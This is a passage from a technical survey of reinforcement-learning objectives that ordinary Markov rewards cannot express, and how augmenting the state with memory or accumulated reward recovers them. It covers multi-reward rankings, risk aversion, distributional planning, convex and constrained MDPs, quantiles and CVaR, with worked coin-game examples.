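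Some designers do care about many runs. For example, a designer might send out a fleet of robots to collect a common dataset and want the fleet as a whole to cover the terrain evenly. If the robots share a memory, the fleet is effectively one agent with one long history, and the entropy of all its visits together is an expected utility. Two robots that each choose between left and right can then go to different places, which scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If they can't communicate and each goes left with probability p, they end up in different places with probability 2p(1 − p), which is not linear in p. They do best by choosing each side with equal probability, for an expected score of about 0.35. To recover the fleet's objective as a reward, the designer therefore needs a memory that covers all the robots.

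### Several rewards at once

Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward can replace several. The agent has k reward functions, and a rule ranks policies using only their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. They prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then some weighted sum of the k rewards also does. The result resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

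The theorem compares rewards on a fixed state space, but it also applies when memory is added to the state, because the augmented MDP is itself an MDP with the same k rewards. So if a reward on the augmented state reproduces the ranking, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too, and that sum requires no memory.

To see how some rules fail, suppose that policy A has expected returns of 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and policy B has returns of 0 and 1. An even mixture of the two has 0.5 under both rewards. The table applies three of the rules that Skalse and Abate discuss to these policies.

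| Rule | A | B | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the smaller expected return | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Count the expected returns that reach 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximise the second, provided that the first reaches 0.5 | 0 | Condition fails | 0.5 |

In all three cases the mixture beats both of its parts. If A and B are the agent's only options, a larger state can't recover the ranking or an optimum, for the same reason as with entropy. The last rule is a constrained MDP, a common way of combining a goal with a safety limit. Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion, showing that constrained MDPs can violate both independence and continuity. In this example, summing the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return, so every policy is optimal, including the right one.

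Skalse and Abate say the first rule fails because the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. This explanation fits a different objective, E[min(G₁, G₂)], which averages the smaller of the two returns in each run. That objective is an expected utility, and a state that includes both running totals recovers it. Skalse and Abate define their rule as the smaller of the two average returns, min(E[G₁], E[G₂]), and adding memory to the state doesn't make this linear in the probabilities of the runs.

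A lexicographic rule ranks policies by the first expected return and uses the second only to break ties. It passes the coin-flip test, because two policies are equally good only if both of their expected returns match, and then a mixture of them has the same returns. But it violates continuity. If a policy D scores 0 on both rewards, then B is better than D, so a weighted sum has to put a positive weight w₂ on the second reward. But a policy that follows A with a tiny probability ε and D otherwise is better than B, so εw₁ has to exceed w₂ for every positive ε, which is impossible. Subramani and colleagues add that some lexicographic rankings can't be represented by any real-valued score for policies, linear or not.

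The optimum is easier to recover. With a large enough weight on the first reward, the weighted sum has the right optimal policies in any finite task of fixed length, and this takes no memory. But it is hard to know how large the weight must be. Skalse and Abate note that a designer who approximates the rule with weights would need some prior knowledge of the best achievable returns.

### Risk aversion

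A larger state can make risk-averse objectives expressible as Markov rewards. Economists often model risk aversion with a concave function of the outcome, so that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate ask whether a second Markov reward on the original states could have a return G₂ that equals such a function of the original return G₁. They prove that if two Markov rewards with the same fixed discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all infinite sequences of transitions the same way, then G₁ = bG₂ + a for some positive b. This rules out the standard exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities.

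The reason is easiest to see with γ = 0.5, where the steps have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A sequence of two transitions i and j can give i any share of the total weight, depending on the steps at which i occurs, just as binary digits can express any fraction. If a third transition k has a reward between those of i and j, some sequence of i and j has the same return as k repeated forever. The second reward ranks all sequences the same way, so it must have the same tie, and its value for k must be at the same relative position between its values for i and j. This holds for every transition, so the two rewards differ only in their zero point and unit.

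All of these risk-averse objectives are expected utilities of the return, however, so they pass the mixture test. If the state includes the running total and the step number, the designer can set each step's reward to the change in the concave function. Skalse and Abate mention a related exception. In a tree-shaped environment, each state can be reached in only one way and therefore records its own history, so G₂ can be any function of G₁. They dismiss this case because writing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not carry over to another one. This objection does not apply when the state includes an explicit running total, because a reward equal to the change in the logarithm of the total depends only on rewards that the agent has received. Their theorem also assumes a fixed discount factor, whereas the utility 1 − 2^(−G) from the previous section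 needed no memory because its discount factor varied with the reward.

### Tasks about what could happen

Two kinds of objective depend on more than the histories that a policy produces. Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it concerns what is possible, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, an ordinary reward can express this task, since the designer can list the states from which the agent can't return. But they prove that no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. Memory doesn't solve this, because a history records what happened and may not show whether a door that the agent never tried was locked. They suggest that the agent learn estimates of what it could achieve from each state and use them as inputs to its reward. The other kind of objective compares policies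 directly, including their behaviour in states that they never reach, as in the steady-state counterexample. Subramani and colleagues prove that no ranking of trajectory distributions can express such comparisons.

### Inside or outside the average

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and determined, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express every ranking the second can. A pattern in their results matches the difference between single-run objectives, which apply a function inside the average, as in E[f(G)], and many-run objectives, which apply it outside, as in f(E[G]).

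The formalisms of the first type are as expressive as arbitrary utilities on whole histories, even with only one reward. The proof chooses the reward and the discount factor so that every history has a different return. For example, if a designer numbers nine transitions from 0 to 8, uses these numbers as rewards and sets γ = 0.1, a history that begins with 3, 7 and 5 has a return that begins 3.75. The function f can then recover the history from the digits. In theory, a single running total is therefore enough memory for any expected utility, but only if the agent can store and use numbers with unlimited precision, which Subramani and colleagues concede computers can't do.

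A function applied after averaging over histories can express objectives that no utility on histories can. One is the earlier goal that an event should happen with probability at least 0.5, with no credit for more. If one policy always brings about the event and another never does, their even mixture is as good as the first policy. Any reward that ranks the first policy above the second must place the mixture strictly between them, so no reward ranks all three correctly, even on a larger state space. Rewarding the event can still recover an optimal policy if the agent is able to make the event certain.

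In endless runs with a discount factor below 1, reward machines can't express every expected utility either. Subramani and colleagues observe that a small change to a policy causes only a small change in its discounted return, while other objectives can change abruptly. For example, a policy that never presses a certain button obeys the rule "never press it" with probability 1, but a policy that presses it once in a million steps on average will eventually break the rule, so its probability of obeying is 0. Without discounting, a reward machine could express this particular rule with one bit of memory, by giving the agent −1 the first time it presses the button.

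Their comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state. The negative results carry over to policies with memory, but some of the positive ones don't. The occupancy measure, which records the expected discounted number of times that each transition occurs, determines the whole trajectory distribution for policies without memory, but not for policies with memory. For example, if going left and going right both lead back to the same state, an agent that flips a coin once and keeps going in the direction it picked has the same occupancy measure as one that flips a new coin at every step. A reward machine that gives reward for repeating the last action distinguishes these agents, but an objective that depends only on the occupancy measure cannot.

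Subramani and colleagues also ask whether objectives beyond expected utility offer much, given that all of them violate continuity or independence. The answer depends on whether only one of the possible histories will happen or all of them will. If there is only one run, a person can reasonably ignore the histories that don't happen, and independence is a plausible requirement. But for the owner of a fleet of robots that can't communicate, all of the runs happen, and one robot's visit to the left is worth less if most of the others went there too.

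## The view that objectives should be optimised without a reward

A designer who can't express an objective as a reward can still try to optimise the objective itself. Ávila Pires and colleagues argue that this is sometimes simpler even when a suitable reward exists, because people write rewards badly. They cite a review by Knox and colleagues (2023) of published rewards for self-driving cars. The reviewers estimate that, even under the most risk-averse of these rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

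In this approach, the designer chooses a function K that scores every possible distribution of outcomes, where an outcome is the initial stock plus the return. A planning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest score. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case where K is the average outcome.

Optimising without a reward still requires a state with memory. Marthe and colleagues (2024) proved that, in undiscounted tasks of fixed length, planning with distributions on the original states can optimise expected utility only when the utility is linear or exponential, and ordinary planning can already handle both cases. The new optimiser can handle more objectives because it is combined with the stock, which gives the state the memory it needs.

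### Planning with whole distributions

Value iteration, the classical planning algorithm, stores one number per state, an estimate of the best expected return from there. Distributional value iteration stores a whole distribution of returns for every pair of state s and stock c. Each round has three steps:

1. For each action, combine the possible rewards r and next states s′ with the distribution stored for s′ and the new stock c′ = (c + r)/γ. This gives the distribution of r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step onwards.
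2. Add c to every outcome and score the result with K.
3. Store the distribution that belongs to the highest-scoring action, or to a random mixture of actions if that scores higher.

In the coin game, suppose that K is the probability of finishing with at least 3. In the first round, the algorithm considers the second state. With a stock of 0, playing safe scores 0 and gambling scores 0.5, so it stores "0 or 3 with equal chance". With a stock of 2, playing safe scores 1, so it stores "1 for certain". In the second round, it adds the coin's payment and gets a return of 0 with probability 0.25 and 3 with probability 0.75, which gives the best possible score of 0.75.

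If K meets the conditions below, the algorithm finds an optimal policy after as many rounds as the task has steps. In discounted tasks that never end, the bound on its error is multiplied by γ each round, so with γ = 0.99 the bound takes about 230 rounds to fall to a tenth of its size. The stored distributions may never converge, because several of them can tie for the best score.

### Why a better future must mean a better present

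Planning backwards from the end works only if an improvement in the future never makes the present worse. This property is called monotonicity, and Ávila Pires and colleagues show that it is equivalent to two conditions on K:

- Indifference to mixtures: suppose one table of distributions scores at least as high as another for every state and stock. If chance then picks the state and stock, the resulting mixture from the first table must also score at least as high.
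- Indifference to the discount: if one distribution scores at least as high as another, this must remain true after multiplying all outcomes of both by γ.

Both conditions follow from how an outcome looks one step earlier. Since γc′ = c + r, we have

c + r + γG′ = γ(c′ + G′)

The outcome from the current step is a probabilistic mixture of the outcomes from the next step, multiplied by γ. If K violates either condition, then in some environment the algorithm can start from an optimal distribution and still derive a suboptimal policy.

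The worst-half average violates the first condition. Suppose the designer uses it directly as K in the coin game. After a 0, playing safe gives a total of 1, while gambling gives 0 or 3 and has a worst-half average of 0. After a 2, playing safe gives 3, while gambling gives 2 or 5 and has a worst-half average of 2. The algorithm therefore always plays safe because that scores higher after either payment, but over the whole game this policy has a worst-half average of only 1, while the best policy reaches 1.5. This is why CVaR needs the search over b.

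A threshold can violate the second condition. Let γ = 0.5, let K be the probability of finishing with at least 3, and let the stock start at 0. The first step gives no reward, and then the agent chooses between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 8. At that point the certain 4 seems to meet the threshold, but discounted to the start it is worth only 2, so the agent should gamble. The designer can fix this by starting the stock at −3 and testing whether the outcome is at least 0. The stock is then −6 at the second step, so the 4 leads to −2 and the 8 leads to 2. This works because multiplying by γ never changes a number's sign.

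The second condition seems to come more from the choice of stock than from the objective. Bäuerle and Glauner (2021) summarised the past differently, with the undivided running total and the current discount γᵗ, and Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that this makes indifference to the discount unnecessary. In the example, an agent whose state records that rewards now count for half as much would gamble even with the original threshold.

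### Endless runs

For infinite discounted runs, the guarantee also needs K to be Lipschitz, meaning that the score changes at most in proportion to the change in the distribution. The size of that change is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

Without the Lipschitz condition, the algorithm can fail. For example, an agent can take a reward of 0 or 1 at every step, forever, and K is the probability of a return above 0. Always taking 1 is optimal, but so is taking 0 now and 1 at every later step, so the algorithm may choose 0. The same tie occurs at every step, and an agent that chooses 0 each time never collects any reward. Nobody has established whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary, although Ávila Pires and colleagues conjecture that some form of continuity is.

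The condition is restrictive because any K that is both Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility. For endless runs, the guarantee therefore includes only objectives that the first view already covers.

### When a reward does the same job

Ávila Pires and colleagues also determine when their problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on the same augmented state. Suppose the objective is the average of f(c₀ + G), where c₀ is the initial stock, and that some α satisfies, for every x,

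f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0)

For expected utilities, this equation expresses indifference to the discount. With f(x) = −|x|, for example, α is γ, and with f(x) = −x² it is γ². The equivalent reward for a step from stock c to stock c′ is

αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

and the agent discounts it by α instead of γ. As with the history reward, the intermediate terms cancel, so a policy's expected return is the average of f(c₀ + G) minus f(c₀). The last term is the same for all policies, so the reward recovers the ranking. For endless runs f has to be Lipschitz, and for runs of limited length the new rewards need finite averages.

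In the apple example, with f(x) = −|x|, no discounting and an initial stock of −3, the formula gives a reward of 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for every further one. Keramati and Gutkin (2011) had already designed the same reward by hand for a model of hunger in which an animal tries to keep its internal state near a set point.

The theorem's converse also holds, so an objective that isn't an expected utility, or isn't indifferent to the discount, has no equivalent reward on the state and stock. In the previous section, every expected utility had an equivalent reward in tasks of fixed length, but there the designer could also put the step number into the state.

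The theorem incorrectly requires α to be below 1 whenever γ is. A threshold at 0 satisfies the equation only with α = 1. The proof assumes that f(γⁿx) approaches f(0) as n grows, which is false if f jumps at 0. The formula still works with α = 1 in tasks of fixed length.

### An objective that no reward can rank

In undiscounted tasks of fixed length, distributional planning can also optimise some objectives that are not expected utilities. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of an objective K under which any chance of a negative total is equally unacceptable. K is 1 if the total is certain to be at least 0, and 0 otherwise. It is indifferent to mixtures, because a mixture has no chance of a negative total exactly when none of its parts does. But it fails the coin-flip test, so it is not an expected utility. A certain total of 1 scores 1, while a certain total of −1 and any mixture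 of the two score 0.

The threshold reward from the coin game, with the threshold lowered to 0, still recovers an optimum here. If some policy avoids a negative total with certainty, every policy that maximises the reward does too. If no policy can, K is 0 for all of them, so every policy is optimal under K. In that case the reward is arguably the better objective, because a policy with a 1% risk of a negative total scores higher than one with a 100% risk, whereas K is 0 for both.

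The advantage of planning directly is clearer with a slightly extended objective. Suppose the designer wants the highest expected total among policies that never finish below 0, and K scores every other policy −1. By the same argument, this K is indifferent to mixtures, so the algorithm can optimise it unchanged. A designer who works with rewards has to choose a penalty for finishing below 0, and the right size depends on the environment. If a policy gains 5 on average but finishes below 0 once in 1,000 runs, the penalty must exceed 5,000. She could avoid the penalty by first working out which actions keep the guarantee and forbidding the rest, but that requires a second algorithm.

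### DηN in gridworlds and Pong

Planning requires a known environment, so Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a learning agent, DηN, a neural network that estimates the distribution of returns for each action from the state and the stock. It picks the action with the highest average of f(c + G). This restricts it to expected utilities, since other objectives may require random choices. It therefore tests whether an agent can learn to use the stock, but not whether it can learn objectives that rewards can't express.

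In the first experiments, the agent moved around a 4 × 4 grid and had to produce a requested return by combining rewards of 2 and −1. One trained agent handled eight requests between −8 and 7, with only the initial stock changing, and its average absolute error was at most 0.15. With γ = 0.5 and only positive rewards, the agent learned to wait until the discounted reward had shrunk to the requested size.

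The same method produced different attitudes to risk. In one grid, the agent could reach a safe cell with a reward of 1, or a cell with a reward of 3 whose neighbours gave a reward of −2 half the time. For small τ it went to the safe cell, and for larger τ it took the risky route more often. Sometimes it got no reward at all, which is never optimal. Estimation errors had made all actions look equally good, so the agent moved at random while repeated division by γ made its negative stock too large for the available rewards to offset.

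A third task was to finish quickly without losing more than a set amount of reward. When the limit was 6 or 7, the best route took three steps, but DηN averaged 4.9 steps with a limit of 6 and 3.4 with a limit of 7. Raising the weight on the limit from 50 to 500 should hardly affect an optimal agent, but DηN's average with a limit of 7 rose to 6.0 steps. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate estimates of the returns.

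In the video game Pong, the agent had to reach a requested score difference, which sometimes meant conceding points on purpose. For requests from −4 to 2, its average error was between 0.14 and 0.29. When asked for 4, it reached only 2.26, probably because it had seen too few such games in training. The researchers had to shorten episodes from thirty minutes to 25 seconds because discounting makes later points count for almost nothing. They also rewrote the stock in recorded games as if each game had started with a different value, and couldn't reproduce the results without doing so.

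Each of these objectives has an exactly or nearly equivalent reward. The experiments include no agent trained on such a reward, so they give no evidence that estimating distributions works better than designing one.

### A reward that keeps changing

Distributional planning can't optimise the entropy of visited states over many runs, because a mixture of policies can score higher than any policy in it. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) takes another approach to objectives that are convex functions of the share of time spent in each state. No fixed reward expresses these objectives in general, so the paper turns the problem into a game between two players.

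The method relies on the fact that a convex function is the highest of all its tangents at every point. If d is the vector of time shares and F(d) is the quantity to minimise, then

F(d) = max over λ of [λ · d − F*(λ)]

Here λ assigns a cost to each state, λ · d is the average cost, and F* (the Fenchel conjugate of F) is a correction that doesn't depend on the policy. One player chooses the costs to maximise the expression, and the other chooses the policy to minimise it. When the costs are fixed, choosing the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is minus the cost.

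For entropy, F is minus the entropy, and its tangent gives each state a reward of −ln d(s), up to a constant. Suppose the agent picks one of two end states per round and has gone left in three rounds out of four. The reward is now −ln 0.75, or about 0.29, for left and −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, for right, so the next policy goes right. Over many rounds the shares approach one half each. The solution is the average over all rounds, which the designer can use by drawing a past policy at random for each run. The latest policy alone always goes to the same side, so its entropy is 0.

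*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) applies the same idea to problems where the averages of several measurements must lie in a convex set. One player adjusts the weights on the measurements by gradient steps, and the other solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the current weights. The output is again a mixture of policies.

Adjusting the policy step by step to raise the entropy would be simpler, but the search can get stuck because an objective can be concave in the state distribution without being concave in the policy's parameters. Mutti and colleagues recount the earlier work that showed this.

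### Multipliers in the state

The changing costs can also become part of the agent's state. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) does this for tasks with several rewards, each of which must accumulate to a given threshold. The standard approach gives each reward a weight, or Lagrange multiplier, and raises it while that reward's total is below the threshold. The paper gives a simple example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy.

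Suppose a guard must spend at least 40% of the time at each of two posts. Fixed weights fail here for the same reason as in the earlier constrained MDP example. The guard's policy can instead depend on the current multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, which change as the guard works. After every step, each multiplier rises by 0.4 and falls by 1 if the guard was at the corresponding post, but never drops below 0. The guard goes to the post with the larger multiplier. If the guard starts at the first post with both multipliers at zero, they become (0, 0.4), then (0.4, 0), then (0, 0.4) again, so the guard alternates between the posts.

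The multipliers summarise the history by a fixed rule, so this is state augmentation, but it doesn't recover the objective through a single reward on the larger state. If the guard maximised λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂, where rᵢ is 1 at post i and 0 elsewhere, and knew how the multipliers move, it would get more reward by neglecting the second post for ten steps and then collecting rewards of 4, 3.4, 2.8 and so on. The guard instead has to learn the best response to each pair of multipliers as if they were permanent.

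Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that running the multiplier updates alongside such a policy yields actions drawn from the optimal policy. The guarantee holds only while the updates continue; if they stop, the guard stays at one post. It also covers only accumulated rewards, whereas many safety requirements apply to every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in a continuous state space such a requirement amounts to infinitely many constraints, each in theory with its own multiplier, while a single multiplier penalises all states alike.

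### The price of a separate algorithm

An ordinary reward works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Each method in this section suits one kind of objective, and the designer has to know which kind she has. Distributional methods also do not cover some natural goals. For example, suppose she wants the returns to follow a given distribution, such as 0 or 1 with equal chance. A certain return of 0 and a certain return of 1 are then equally bad, but an even mixture of the two is perfect, so the goal violates indifference to mixtures. Moghimi and Ku (2025), working in parallel with Ávila Pires and colleagues, developed a related distributional method for a wider class of risk measures than CVaR.

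Direct methods do have an advantage when objectives change. A learned return distribution is not tied to any particular K, so the designer can score an old policy on a new objective without further training. If she has several old policies, she can also follow whichever one scores best on the new objective at each state and stock. Under the conditions above, the combined policy is at least as good as each of them.

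Combining different kinds of objective is harder. Suppose the owner of a fleet of robots wants even coverage of the terrain and a high average return in the worst tenth of runs. Coverage requires the game with changing costs, and the tail average requires the stock and a search over b. For a fixed b, the combined objective is concave in the distribution over states and stocks, so she can solve it by playing the game. But she would have to play the whole game on the larger state for each value of b she tries.

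## Tracking accumulated reward for threshold, variance and tail-risk objectives

Many objectives about accumulated reward don't need a search over b, because one reward on the state and the stock ranks all policies correctly. The simplest example is reaching a target total in an undiscounted task. The stock starts at minus the target, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the final stock is at least 0.

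At the second step of the coin game, where playing safe pays 1 and gambling pays 0 or 3, the best chance of success depends only on the stock:

- With a stock of −1 or more, playing safe always succeeds.
- With a stock from −3 up to but not including −1, only gambling can succeed, and it does so half the time.
- With a stock below −3, the agent fails whatever it does.

These three lines cover every target. For a target of 3, they give the same 0.75 as before. The agent can also reach a total of 1 with certainty and a total of 5 with probability 0.25.

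Any other expected utility of the undiscounted total works the same way, with f(total) as the final reward instead of 1 or 0.

### Functions of the reward sequence

Some objectives depend on the individual rewards instead of their total. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average of an arbitrary function f of the reward sequence. The designer chooses a summary of the past rewards that can be updated from the latest one, and the agent's new reward at each step is the change in f. If f is the highest reward of the run, the summary is the running maximum m, with

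m′ = max(m, r)

and the new reward is max(0, r − m). In Kreps's example of the house seller, offers of 3, 7 and 5 give rewards of 3, 4 and 0, which add up to the highest offer.

Nägele and colleagues give similar constructions for the lowest reward, the Sharpe ratio and the product of the rewards. The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare strategies, is the mean of the gains divided by their standard deviation. Its summary consists of the mean gain so far, the mean squared gain and the number of steps.

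They tested the method on a simulated lunar lander that had to land safely without ever going too fast. Agents penalized for their top speed found better trade-offs between landing well and staying slow than agents penalized for their squared speed at every step. The per-step penalty is a common substitute for the top-speed penalty because it needs no memory.

Results were more mixed on an investment task in which agents traded 11 stock indices. In the training years, agents trained on the exact Sharpe ratio achieved an average Sharpe ratio of 13.33, against 10.51 for agents trained on a standard approximation. In later years that neither group had seen, the averages were 0.51 and 0.53, so the exact objective had mostly helped the agents fit the training data better.

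### Why the total has to be in the state

Without the stock, an agent has to choose the same way after a good start as after a bad one. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, derive their result about linear and exponential utilities from two requirements for planning backwards on the original states. One is the independence axiom. The other is a translation property, which says that adding the same amount to all outcomes must never reverse a preference between two distributions. For an expected utility f, this means that every past total c has numbers a > 0 and d such that, for all x,

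f(c + x) = a · f(x) + d

Apart from constants, the only continuous functions that satisfy this are linear and exponential, up to shifting and rescaling. An exponential utility satisfies it because e^(λ(c + x)) = e^(λc) · e^(λx), so the past reward c only multiplies the value of every future by the same positive number. The utility 1 − 2^(−G), which needed no memory in an earlier section, is exponential.

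In the coin game, an agent that maximises the average of −e^(−λG) always gambles if λ is below about 0.48 and always plays safe if λ is above it. Unlike the best policy for reaching a total of at least 3, it never switches according to the coin.

The theorem covers objectives that change continuously with the distribution of returns. It doesn't apply to quantiles, which can jump, but Marthe and colleagues note that quantiles violate independence anyway. Discounting also rules out exponential utilities unless the agent tracks time, because the same future calls for a different λ at each step. Marthe and colleagues say that putting the accumulated reward into the state doesn't contradict their result, although they think the resulting algorithms need much more computation in practice.

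### Quantiles

The value-at-risk at level α is the α-quantile of the total reward, so at α = 0.5 it is the median. No reward function ranks policies by a quantile, because ranking by expected total reward always satisfies the independence axiom and ranking by a quantile can violate it. But the probability of missing a given target is an expected utility, so a designer can find the best quantile by minimizing that probability for different targets.

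*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) tracks accumulated reward by including the remaining distance to a target in the state. For a given target, it looks for the policy with the lowest probability of finishing at or below that target. If this probability is less than α, the policy's α-quantile is above the target, and the next target can be higher.

Suppose a designer wants the highest median in the coin game and first tries a target of 1. An agent that gambles after a 0 finishes at or below 1 only a quarter of the time, so its median is above 1. At a target of 3, every policy finishes at or below 3 with probability at least 0.75, so no median can exceed 3. The policy that gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 2 has a median of 3.

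### Deriving the formula for CVaR

A quantile ignores how bad the outcomes below it are, whereas CVaR averages them. The formula for CVaR from the first section can be written as

CVaR = max over b of [b − (1/τ) · E[(b − G)⁺]]

where (b − G)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return misses b, or 0 if it doesn't. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, take this formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002).

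To see why it holds, fix a policy and raise b slightly. The first term grows at a rate of 1, and the average shortfall grows at a rate equal to the probability of a return below b. The whole expression therefore changes at a rate of

1 − P(G < b)/τ

It rises as b increases while less than a fraction τ of the returns are below b, and falls once more than τ are, so it is highest when b is the τ-quantile, q.

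The worst fraction τ of outcomes consists of all returns below q, plus enough returns of exactly q to make up the fraction. The average of this group is q minus its average shortfall below q. Returns outside the group have no shortfall, so the group's average shortfall is E[(q − G)⁺]/τ. This gives the formula at b = q.

A designer who wants the best CVaR has to maximise over policies and over b, and the order doesn't matter. She can therefore write

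best CVaR = max over b of [b − (1/τ) · min over policies of E[(b − G)⁺]]

The inner problem is an ordinary expected utility for each b.

### Solving it for every b at once

Bäuerle and Ott solve the inner problem by adding a variable to the state. They work with costs, and the variable is the threshold beyond which further costs matter. For rewards, it is the amount still missing, which starts at b and becomes (b − r)/γ after a reward of r. This is the stock with its sign reversed. In the augmented problem, the agent receives nothing until the end, when it is penalized by the final shortfall.

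Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, write this as a backward recursion for undiscounted tasks. Let V(s, b) be the smallest expected shortfall from state s when b is still missing. At the end, V(s, b) is b or 0, whichever is larger. Before that,

V(s, b) = min over actions of E[V(s′, b − r)]

where s′ is the next state and the value on the right belongs to the next step.

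In the second state of the coin game, the recursion gives the following values.

| Amount still missing | Best action | Smallest expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Safe | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | Safe | b − 1 |
| 2 to 3 | Gamble | b/2 |
| 3 or more | Gamble | b − 1.5 |

Before the coin flip, the smallest expected shortfall is the average of the values for b and b − 2. The last four columns of the next table show b − (1/τ) · shortfall, the best score any policy can reach at that b.

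| Initial b | Smallest expected shortfall | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | −3 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −5 | 0 | 1.67 | 2.5 |

The highest number in each column is the best CVaR at that risk level. For the worst quarter of outcomes, the best CVaR is 1, which the agent gets by playing safe after a 0. For the worst half and the worst three quarters, the best b is 3, and the agent gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 2. At τ = 1, CVaR is the expected total, and the best policy is to always gamble. The best policy changes at τ = 0.375 and τ = 0.875.

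Each row of the table is a different starting point in the same augmented problem, so one backward pass covers all values of b. The shortfalls don't depend on τ, so the same pass covers all risk levels too. Bäuerle and Ott describe each value of b as a separate problem, which makes the search seem to need more computation than it does.

For τ = 0.5, the score is 1 everywhere between b = 1 and b = 2, so a search that moves b uphill in small steps could stop there. Bäuerle and Ott also find that the score can have several peaks as b varies. A grid search is safe because the score never rises faster than b. If the designer tries values of b that are 0.01 apart, her best score is at most 0.01 below the true maximum.

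For infinite-horizon discounted problems, Bäuerle and Ott prove that the recursion has a unique solution and that finite-horizon solutions converge to it. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, planning 100 steps ahead gives the expected excess cost with an error of less than 0.0003.

Their numerical example is a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games. She wins each game with probability 0.8 and can bet any whole number of units up to what she has. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected final capital, but she ends with either 160 or nothing. In simulations, this strategy averaged 0 over the worst 51% of outcomes, while the CVaR-optimal policy for that level averaged 12.31. For the worst 2.5%, the best policy was never to bet, which leaves her with 5.

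### Why the search finds an optimal policy

Let b* be the value of b with the highest score, and let π* be a policy with the smallest expected shortfall at b*. The CVaR of π* is the maximum of its scores over all b, so it is at least its score at b*. That score is the highest any policy reaches at any b, which is the best possible CVaR, so π* is CVaR-optimal.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives another reason why the agent never needs to randomise. For a fixed initial b, the expected shortfall is linear in the agent's action probabilities, so mixing actions can't be better than choosing the best single one.

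This argument also seems to settle a question left open by Meggendorfer (2022), *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*. In that paper, an agent must reach a goal, each step before the goal has a positive whole-number cost, and the objective is the CVaR of the total cost. Meggendorfer proves that the best policy can need exponentially large memory and conjectures that it never needs randomness. The policy uses that memory to track the remaining budget. For the best b, there are only finitely many combinations of state and remaining budget, and once the budget is gone, all further costs count in full. This gives an ordinary shortest-path problem on a larger state space, which has a deterministic optimal policy.

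The best b is a quantile of the optimal policy's returns, but the designer can't find it by optimising the quantile first. In an example from Bäuerle and Ott, an agent chooses between a certain cost of 0.5 and a gamble that costs 0 or 2 with equal chance. Under their definition of the median, the gamble's median cost is 0, so minimising the median selects the gamble. But the average cost over the worst half of outcomes is 2 for the gamble and only 0.5 for the certain option. In a similar example from Meggendorfer, one option is better on both the quantile and the expected cost but worse on CVaR.

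### What the search recovers

The search over b recovers a CVaR-optimal policy for one particular environment, but no reward ranks policies by CVaR. Suppose the coin pays 10 or 12 instead of 0 or 2. All totals rise by 10, and the best b for τ = 0.5 rises from 3 to 13. If the designer keeps b = 3, no policy has a shortfall, so all policies get the same score. The CVaR reward therefore requires a new search when the environment changes, whereas a reward for reaching a fixed target remains correct in any environment.

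The wrong ranking does limited harm, because a policy's score at any fixed b is never higher than its CVaR. At b = 3, for example, the policy that plays safe after a 0 and gambles after a 2 scores 0.5, although its worst-half average is 1. If training stops early with a policy whose score at b* is 0.1 below the optimum, that policy's CVaR is at most 0.1 below the best possible CVaR.

Bäuerle and Ott also suggest that the decision-maker could choose b directly instead of τ. The objective is then an expected utility, so one reward ranks all policies correctly and no search is needed. The agent's plans also become consistent, because after a first reward of r, the rest of the plan is still optimal for the amount that is now missing. An agent that kept τ = 0.5 and replanned from scratch at the second step would abandon its plan and play safe after a first reward of 0. Choosing b may also be more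 natural for the operators of a stormwater network, if they know how much discharge starts to cause damage. But fixing b changes the objective, and two designers who agree on b may disagree on τ.

The search also works when the agent must learn about its environment. Wang and colleagues developed an algorithm that plans on the augmented state and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

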